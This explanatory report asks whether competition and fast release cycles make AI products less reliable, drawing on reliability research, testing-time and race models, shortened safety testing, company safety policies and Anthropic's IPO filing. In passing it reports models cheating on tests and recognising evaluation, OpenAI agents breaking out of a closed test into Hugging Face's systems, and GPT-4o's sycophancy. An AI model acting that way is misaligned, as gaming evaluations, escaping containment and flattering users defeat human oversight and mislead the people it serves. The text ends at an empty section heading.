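# Do commercial pressure and fast release cycles make AI products less reliable?

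## What does reliability mean for an AI product, and how are products released?

An AI product is software that takes most of its behaviour from a trained model rather than from rules that programmers wrote. The best-known recent products run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. Many newer products are agents, in which a language model works over many steps, using tools to search a database, send a message or move money. A small number of companies build the underlying models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Many more firms build products using these models.

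Model developers release new versions every few weeks, under pressure from competitors, revenue targets, customers and investors to release sooner. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether this commercial pressure makes the products less reliable, partly because they use the word "better" for several different properties.

### Capability, reliability and safety

An airline's customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the booking, check the refund policy, and then issue or refuse a refund. Its capability is what it can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report capability as a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that the system completes. Its reliability is how consistently it does what it should under the conditions of use, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Safety is the part of reliability that covers how much harm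 a failure does and whether the agent stays within its limits.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent of this kind to show how reliability differs from capability. The same customer sends the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and the agent approves it three times and denies it twice. This agent scores 60%, the same as an agent that always handles the same 60% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest. The airline can work around the consistent agent's failures by learning which requests fail and sending those to staff. If the inconsistent agent has a 60% chance of getting each request right, it will get all five identical requests right only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵).

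Safety needs its own measure. The airline may forbid refunds above $500 without a supervisor and require an identity check before the agent opens an account. If the agent skips the check for a genuine customer, no harm is done that time, but a stranger with a guessed booking number could get through the same way. Severity matters as much as frequency. Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 2% of conversations at an average cost of $10, and agent B does so in 0.1% at an average cost of $5,000. The expected loss per conversation is 20 cents for A and $5 for B, although B breaks rules one-twentieth as often. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

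Classical reliability engineering has an older and stricter definition of reliability, the probability that a system does its job without failing over a stated period and under stated conditions. This definition fits a refund agent badly, as Rabanser and colleagues concede. Nobody has settled what counts as a failure (for example, whether a correct refund after a skipped identity check is a success), customers can type anything, and the databases and policies around the agent keep changing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim means little without a definition of failure, a description of the intended conditions, and evidence from those conditions.

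Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that two imperfect agents with equal scores can behave very differently. How much the difference matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one refund request in ten may still save work if a clerk reads each proposed refund before the money moves, but without that check every failure reaches a customer.

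### How small errors compound

An AI agent may need a dozen steps to process a single refund, and larger jobs take hundreds. The standard illustration assumes that a task has N steps, that the agent gets each step right with independent probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability p^N. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

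| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost never | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula behind the last column: the length at which success drops to a level s is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes that length about ten times longer. Moving from 99% to 99.9% is such a cut, though it adds less than one point on a test of single steps. Both sides of the dispute about fast releases can use this arithmetic, because a slight improvement in the next version can make much longer tasks possible, and a slight deterioration that a short test would hardly detect can make them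 fail.

Real agents do not follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues tested its assumption of a constant error rate with a simple task. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and had the model keep a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models completed the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100, so mistakes made further mistakes more likely. "Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect.

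On more realistic tasks, success rates depart from the compounding prediction in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of increasing length and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 22.2% of the long tasks, below the 33.0% predicted by compounding its short-task score. But the ten-model average rose slightly, to 52.1%, on the very long tasks. If all steps were equally hard, constant and independent errors could not produce this rise. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Its alternative is that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet predict which.

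Most importantly, the simple formula leaves out recovery. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds it with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost for good. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, an error enters a clean run with probability 3% per step, and a contaminated run is lost for good with probability 5% per step. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent catches and repairs an existing error with probability 25% per step, about six in ten survive, even though errors enter clean runs at the same rate.

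Agents do not always correct their errors, even when the evidence is available. Wang and colleagues used a language model, Claude, to read the full records of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover and go on to succeed. The figures are therefore more useful for identifying where repair is missing than for estimating how rare it is.

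Designers can also add error correction outside the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that splits a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrects errors in each one. The method works when the model is likely to get each piece right and no single wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. Looking up a fare rule probably meets that condition, but deciding whether a customer's account of a missed connection is true may not, because the model can give the same wrong answer on repeated attempts.

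### From training to rollback

To prepare a release, the developer first trains a base model on a large amount of text, then shapes its behaviour in a second phase called post-training. According to OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2025), post-training starts with fine-tuning the base model on a broad set of ideal responses. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers with one or more reward signals and adjusting the model towards answers that score well.

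The next step is pre-release evaluation, in which the developer or outsiders test the new version. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, lists the checks OpenAI used before a 2025 update: automated tests of capability and behaviour, trials by expert staff who look for anything odd, safety tests in high-risk fields, and A/B tests. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others the old, and the developer compares how long each group stays and how often it presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

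Many developers also use a new model inside the company before releasing it to the public, or without ever releasing it. This internal deployment exposes the model to real work, but employees who know its quirks don't represent ordinary customers well. In a staged release, the developer then gives the model to a small group of outside users and widens access as results come in. Developers are cautious because so many people may eventually use the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) reported that ChatGPT, its chat product, had 500 million weekly users. At that scale, a fault that affects one user in a thousand would affect half a million people in a week.

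After release, the developer monitors the system. For agents, Pan and colleagues want monitoring to cover refusals to act, human overrides, tool errors and unusual sequences of actions, with incidents weighted by severity. If the new version performs badly, the developer can order a rollback, which replaces it with the previous version. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after the update made the product sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. A rollback restores the earlier model but doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If a faulty refund agent has paid the wrong people or sent a thousand false promises, those payments and promises remain.

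The airline has its own release process in addition to the developer's. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to the booking system, tests the result and perhaps starts with one route. When the developer replaces the model, much of that testing no longer applies to the system in use. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting every affected part whenever the model, the instructions or the tools change, because earlier results may no longer hold.

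### Why a new model is not a patch

A conventional software patch changes specific lines of code. If a refund program mishandles leap years, an engineer corrects that calculation and leaves the rest of the code alone. Patches do break things, sometimes badly, but the engineer can see exactly what changed and focus the tests there.

A language model's behaviour, including how it applies a refund policy, comes from billions of numerical weights that training adjusts together, so improving one behaviour can unintentionally change others. Replacing the whole model can change the agent's tone, its reading of ambiguous requests, its use of tools and its response to the airline's instructions all at once. A new model can score higher on benchmarks and still be worse in other ways. Interconnects reported in 2025 that many programmers still thought Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, was worse than its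 predecessor because it invented facts and behaved oddly. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they concern qualities that headline benchmarks largely leave out.

The GPT-4o update shows how a new release can weaken an existing safeguard. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, probably made the model even more sycophantic. Nobody had removed a safeguard on purpose, and the automated tests and A/B tests had generally looked good. This is OpenAI's own account, which it stated as a belief rather than a proven finding.

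Fixes enforced outside the model survive a change of model better than fixes written into its instructions. If the airline's payment software refuses any transfer above $500 without a supervisor's code, the limit holds whichever model the chatbot uses. If the limit exists only in the model's instructions, the airline is relying on the new model to interpret them as the old one did. That assumption needs checking with each new model, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the effect of rephrased instructions on agents' performance still varies considerably between models. Pan and colleagues recommend an external gate that the agent cannot switch off or alter.

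### How often new models arrive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability, calculated in 2026 that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 to February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two explanations, that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took a long time to match and that competition has since become fiercer.

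A release cycle is the time between one public version of a company's product and the next, and the release dates in Epoch's data give a rough measure of it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and followed it with versions 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 by the end of May 2026, at intervals of 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026, with gaps of four to eight weeks, counting the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. Companies choose their own version numbers, so some of these updates may be small. A short gap also doesn't prove that testing was short, since a developer can work on several versions in parallel.

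Ten leading Chinese AI companies launched 16 models in September 2026, according to a count by the newspaper Nikkei, reported by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV estimated that the major American developers released 10 to 12 or more that month, but it included updates, variants and specialised sub-tiers, so the two figures can't be used to compare the countries. Together they come to about one launch or update per day.

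Supporters of fast release argue that an AI product faces real conditions only when people use it, so a developer who releases early, watches for failures and fixes them will make the product reliable sooner than one who tests in private. They call this approach iterative deployment. They also argue that frequent, small releases keep each failure small and give users time to adapt.

Critics argue that nobody should depend on an AI system for safety-critical functions, where a failure can kill, injure or cause other severe harm, until long design and testing have shown it to be acceptably safe. They believe commercial pressure reduces this work and leaves users and bystanders to discover the remaining faults.

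## Does competition make companies release AI products too early?

Each extra week of testing costs a company sales but removes faults that could cost it money later. A company releases too early if it stops testing sooner than it would if it had to pay for all the harm a failure causes, including harm to customers and strangers. Competition can cause this by making delay more expensive.

### How a company chooses its testing time

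A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Let t be the number of weeks of testing and r the revenue the company loses for each week of delay. Let p₀ be the probability of a serious failure if nobody tests the product, k the rate at which testing reduces that probability, and L the company's own loss if the failure happens. After t weeks of testing the failure probability is p₀·e^(−kt), so the company's expected cost is:

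r·t + L·p₀·e^(−kt)

The first term grows by the same amount every week. The second shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, because each week of testing removes the same fraction of a smaller remaining risk. The company should stop when another week would cost more than it saves, which happens at:

t = ln(k·p₀·L / r) / k

If k·p₀·L is smaller than r, even the first week costs more than it saves, and the company does best by releasing at once.

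Here is an example with invented numbers. An untested product has a 20% chance of a serious failure, testing removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each week (k = 0.1), and a failure would cost the company $500 million. In the first row of the table, delay costs the company $2 million a week. In the second, a rival's launch has raised that to $8 million. The third row keeps the $8 million but counts the total harm from a failure, including harm to people outside the company, as $2 billion.

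| Cost of a week's delay | Loss counted | Best testing time | Chance of failure at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $500 million | 16 weeks | 4% |
| $8 million | $500 million | 2 weeks | 16% |
| $8 million | $2 billion | 16 weeks | 4% |

The product and the tests are the same in the first two rows, but the chance of failure at release is four times higher in the second. If the company tests at all, that chance is r/(kL), which doesn't depend on the initial risk p₀. A company with a riskier product will test it for longer but stop at the same level of remaining risk, and competition raises that level by raising r.

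The third row shows why the company's choice can be bad for everyone else. Testing for 16 weeks instead of two would leave the company about $51 million worse off but reduce total expected costs by about $129 million. The company bears only a quarter of the harm and has no financial reason to consider the rest.

This comparison treats the company's lost revenue as a loss to society, which is only partly right. If customers buy a rival's product while they wait, the revenue moves from one company to another. The cost of delay to society is then below $8 million a week, and the best testing time is longer than 16 weeks. But a useful product may be worth more to its users than they pay for it, and a delay deprives them of that benefit too. So a company that shortens its testing because customers badly need the product may be doing the right thing.

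How long a new model is likely to stay ahead of its rivals also affects r. A week's delay would have shortened GPT-4's 352 days at the top of Epoch AI's index by about a fiftieth. The typical lead since then has been seven weeks, and a week's delay would shorten it by a seventh if rivals kept to their own schedules.

### A race with one winner

The cost of delay is fixed in the testing-time model, but in practice it depends on what rivals do, and they are making the same calculation. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

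Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is what the researchers call enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

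The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as ability matters more to the outcome relative to cutting corners.

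Setting μ = 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A disaster is worth zero to every team, including the one that causes it, but the teams still cut precautions when being careful could mean losing.

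The researchers were surprised by the effect of information. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to move fast enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting its precautions further. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead leaves room for few precautions. AI companies publish benchmark scores and have short leads, which puts them nearer to the last column of the table than to the third. Rumours can have the same effect. According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, in 2026 OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved one.

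Adding teams can reduce the risk if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The model has one race, one winner and one prize, and each unit of precaution lowers a competitor's score by one unit. It has no customers, courts or regulators. Real AI companies share a market, compete again with each release and lose business when a product works badly. Some precautions also improve the product, since an AI system that follows instructions more closely is both safer and easier to sell. The model fits a race to build the first superhuman system much better than it fits ordinary product releases, such as a new version of an airline's refund agent, and it doesn't measure how far real companies have cut their precautions.

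### Have companies cut their testing time?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight OpenAI staff and outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found concerning capabilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to release, testers expected to have less than a week. One of them called the change "reckless". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

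The timing fits the idea that competition shortens testing. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months when no rival was close, and it tested o3 when DeepSeek and others were releasing strong models. But this compares only two models, and many other things changed at OpenAI between them.

Outside testers made similar complaints in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they got days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Developers give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributed both the short testing periods and the limited access to this dependence.

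Axios also reported that the tests are becoming less informative. Models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise when they are being tested, and good tests cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a realistic test of hacking ability would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

In the testing-time model, less informative tests mean a lower k, which can lead a company to test less. Suppose k falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the earlier example, with delay costing $8 million a week. The first week of testing would then save about $5 million and cost $8 million, so the company would do best financially by skipping testing, even though the product is as dangerous as before.

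Shorter testing doesn't by itself prove lower reliability, because a rise in k can shorten testing while also reducing the chance of failure. Software can now run tests in hours that once took people weeks. If automation doubles k to 0.2 and delay costs $2 million a week, the company's best testing time falls from 16 weeks to about eleven and a half, while the chance of failure at release falls from 4% to 2%. Smaller updates also need less testing. If an update starts with half the risk and k is still 0.1, the company can stop testing about seven weeks earlier and still release it with a 4% chance of failure. A few days of outside testing may also follow months of tests inside the company, some on earlier versions of the same model.

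To find out whether shorter testing has made products less reliable, researchers would need testing records and later failure rates for many releases, and would have to account for how hard each model was to test. Neither the testers' accounts nor OpenAI's reply includes such data. People unhappy with their testing time are also more likely to talk to reporters than satisfied people. The most specific evidence is that dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 took two months to find. A test lasting less than a week could have missed them, although testers who now know what to look for might find the same capabilities sooner.

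### When small departures become normal

Critics of fast releases sometimes compare AI companies with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation gradually comes to accept something it would once have treated as a warning.

In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. The designers had not expected this. The engineers analysed the damage and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, so the flights continued. Later flights brought more damage, some of it worse, but the shuttle returned each time, and they came to accept the risk of damage that the design was not supposed to allow. The night before Challenger's last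 launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in very cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The seal failed and all seven astronauts died.

Vaughan concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly risked lives. In her account, pressure to keep to the launch schedule had shaped what they considered normal. If she is right, honest and careful people inside an AI company could lower its standards without deciding to.

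The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident, but that record was weak evidence of safety. A vehicle with a one-in-twenty chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 flights safely about 29% of the time. AI companies can make the same mistake of treating a lack of disasters as proof of safety. If a model gets a month of testing and nothing terrible happens, a month becomes the standard, and two weeks for the next model looks like a small reduction.

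A company may also fail to notice when something has gone wrong, and so think its record is better than it is. According to Hindustan Times, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. At first nobody at OpenAI noticed. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed other unexpected test activity that they had missed at the time.

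The comparison with Challenger is weaker in other ways. NASA's engineers had a design standard and could inspect damaged O-rings. AI developers have no agreed standard for how long to test, and a shorter test can be better than a longer one. Chatbots also fail often, mostly in small ways, and their users complain, so developers get many more corrections than NASA did. These corrections help with common faults but are less useful against rare, severe failures, because a product can run for a long time before the first one happens. The shuttle's boosters also stayed much the same from one flight to the next, while each new AI model behaves differently from the last, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI company than it was for NASA.

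### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have written competition into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

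In February 2026, Anthropic went further and rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, dropping a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to the news outlets Semafor and Transformer, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model with public information, in which the leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

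The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a less careful rival is going to release a similar product anyway, a company that holds back loses customers and influence without reducing the danger to the public. But if several companies follow the same rule, one company's release gives the others a reason to relax their requirements, and their releases then give the first company a reason to relax further. Each step can look justified, although nobody has shown that the lower standard is safe. Each company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside.

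Companies that follow a rule tying their caution to their rivals' behavior could also slow down together, since each would be willing to wait if the others did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's position this way. He concludes from its share prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

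The clauses are stronger evidence than anonymous complaints because the companies wrote and published them. They show that rivals' behaviour can affect how much caution a company requires of itself, but not that either company has released a particular product early for this reason.

### Investors and the income from new models

The prospectus that Mowshowitz analysed is the most detailed public account of the financial pressure on an AI developer. Anthropic filed it in October 2026, before its initial public offering. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Azhar (2026) gives the same figure in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* and concludes that new models seem key to growth.

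Stopping model releases for six months would not necessarily cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue, because customers who move to a new model would often have kept paying for the old one. The loss would depend on how many customers left for a rival, which the prospectus figures don't show.

Anthropic's revenue figures suggest that many customers could leave quickly. About 83% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges rather than regular subscriptions, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, and many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Cheaper products are also close behind, with freely downloadable models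 trailing the best commercial ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A year at that rate would roughly cover the next twelve months of payments and leave almost nothing for other costs. Later payments depend on growth, which has slowed. The analyst Henry Blodget, quoted in The Irish Times, calculated that monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September.

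In the short term, though, Anthropic can afford to wait. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion. A smaller company with the same ratio of promises to revenue but no such reserve would find a long delay much harder to survive.

Anthropic warned investors about the conflict between speed and safety. Yeni Şafak reports its warning that precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a second warning, that new models could develop too quickly for the company to have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so these warnings are not predictions. Jay Ritter, a finance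 professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common.

Elsewhere in its filing, Anthropic presented its speed to investors as an advantage. The company uses its Claude models to help build their successors, and Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, quotes its belief that this use is "continuously accelerating our pace of development and further strengthening our leadership position". Morningstar's interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could ever slow product releases. An investor who follows this advice may only want to know the risk, but may also sell when a release is delayed.

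Shareholders have little formal power to hurry Anthropic. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust will do much for safety. He describes it as a body for good corporate governance and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

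On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise is hard to reconcile with a policy that makes pauses depend on the company's lead. In its defence, Anthropic can point out that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, a decision it disclosed in its prospectus, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). But it made that decision before it had public shareholders, and by the start of December it had been listed for less than two weeks.

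### Why a company might wait

Competition also gives companies a reason not to release bad products, because customers disappointed by a new model can switch to a rival's. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower third quarter to customers' dislike of three successive models, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI had an impressive rival model. If he is right, releasing those models quickly did not protect the company's revenue. This is a commentator's judgement, though, and he also mentions seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data.

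In the testing-time model, damage to reputation and legal liability both add to L, the cost of a failure to the company itself. If courts made the company in the earlier example pay for all $2 billion of harm, its own best testing time would rise from two weeks to 16, even if it cared only about its own losses and faced as much competition as before. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic listed product liability and damage to its reputation among its risks. Liability works fully only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay for it. Anthropic could pay for most accidents, but a start-up that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model may have few assets, and bankruptcy would cap its loss far below the harm it could do.

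Business customers probably give AI companies their strongest commercial reason to be careful. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. An airline that spends that much on a refund agent has staff who can test the agent, and the airline can demand guarantees in its contract. Some customers pay extra for better models. Yeni Şafak reports that free, open models handled more than half of the text traffic at Vercel, a platform for software developers, in August 2026, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. These figures don't show whether customers were paying for dependability or capability.

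Customers can only reward reliability that they can see. An airline will soon notice an AI agent that refuses one valid refund in ten. But if the agent makes a disastrous payment once in a thousand requests, there is about an 82% chance that a trial of 200 requests will include no such payment. If a supplier spent two more months removing this fault, its product would usually look no better in the trial than a rival's product released two months earlier.

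## What is the case for improving AI products by releasing them early?

A company's own tests, like a customer's trial, miss rare faults because they include too few conversations. Suppose a refund agent makes a mistake once in 100,000 conversations. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. In a million conversations with real customers, the mistake will almost certainly appear, probably about ten times.

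Testers also cover only the situations they can imagine. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes nearly two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but many of the hundreds of people and groups it stopped from misusing the model were doing something else, such as writing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI had a commercial interest in concluding that selling access taught it more than research could, but it had little reason to invent these examples of its own mistaken predictions.

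### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI first tried a version of this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the other three, each larger than the last, in May, August and November, rather than giving one model to more and more users. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In its August *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that misuse or a research partner's findings could change the plan.

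The findings were reassuring but limited. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a survey in which researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the models' text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. The small difference between the top two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the danger was small or that misuse was hard to detect. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

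A developer can stage a release only while it controls the technology. Several outside researchers copied GPT-2 in whole or in part during its staged release, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and one announced that he would publish his copy. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's weights leaked after 12 days. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so the developer can no longer roll back the release.

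In 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through its own servers instead of publishing the model's weights. It started with a private trial, monitored how people used the model, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. This let it act on what it learned from users, which it could not do with GPT-2 after publishing that model's weights.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so developers should learn through "a tight feedback loop" of releases and corrections. If they deployed weaker systems first, humanity could face fewer situations in which it had only one chance to get things right. A gradual transition would also give governments time to regulate. Altman added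 that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) argued that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". At the time, OpenAI presented learning from release as an addition to long testing like GPT-4's.

According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the argument should hold if AI progress is continuous, because each system is then good practice for the next. If AI instead jumped suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and would need to be far more cautious than today's systems seem to require. OpenAI had come to believe in continuous progress, and attributed its caution over GPT-2 to its older view that progress would be sudden. It still expected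 that some future models might be too risky for general release, and said it might restrict those to trusted users or controlled settings.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote its 2022 lessons, disputed this history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given what people knew at the time. Fortune (2025) reported his more serious objection, which was that he thought the new account nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage and OpenAI can agree that release teaches developers a lot and still disagree about who has to prove what beforehand. The apparent lack of harm from GPT-2 doesn't settle that disagreement,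 because a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

The claim that gradual release helps society adapt is harder to test. People get more warning from a series of gradually improving systems than from a sudden leap, but releasing more versions per year doesn't give anyone more time to adapt. An airline clerk may spend a month learning which refund requests an AI agent gets wrong, only for the next model to get different ones wrong. Legislatures usually take years to write a law, far longer than any model now stays in the lead.

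### How reliability grows with use

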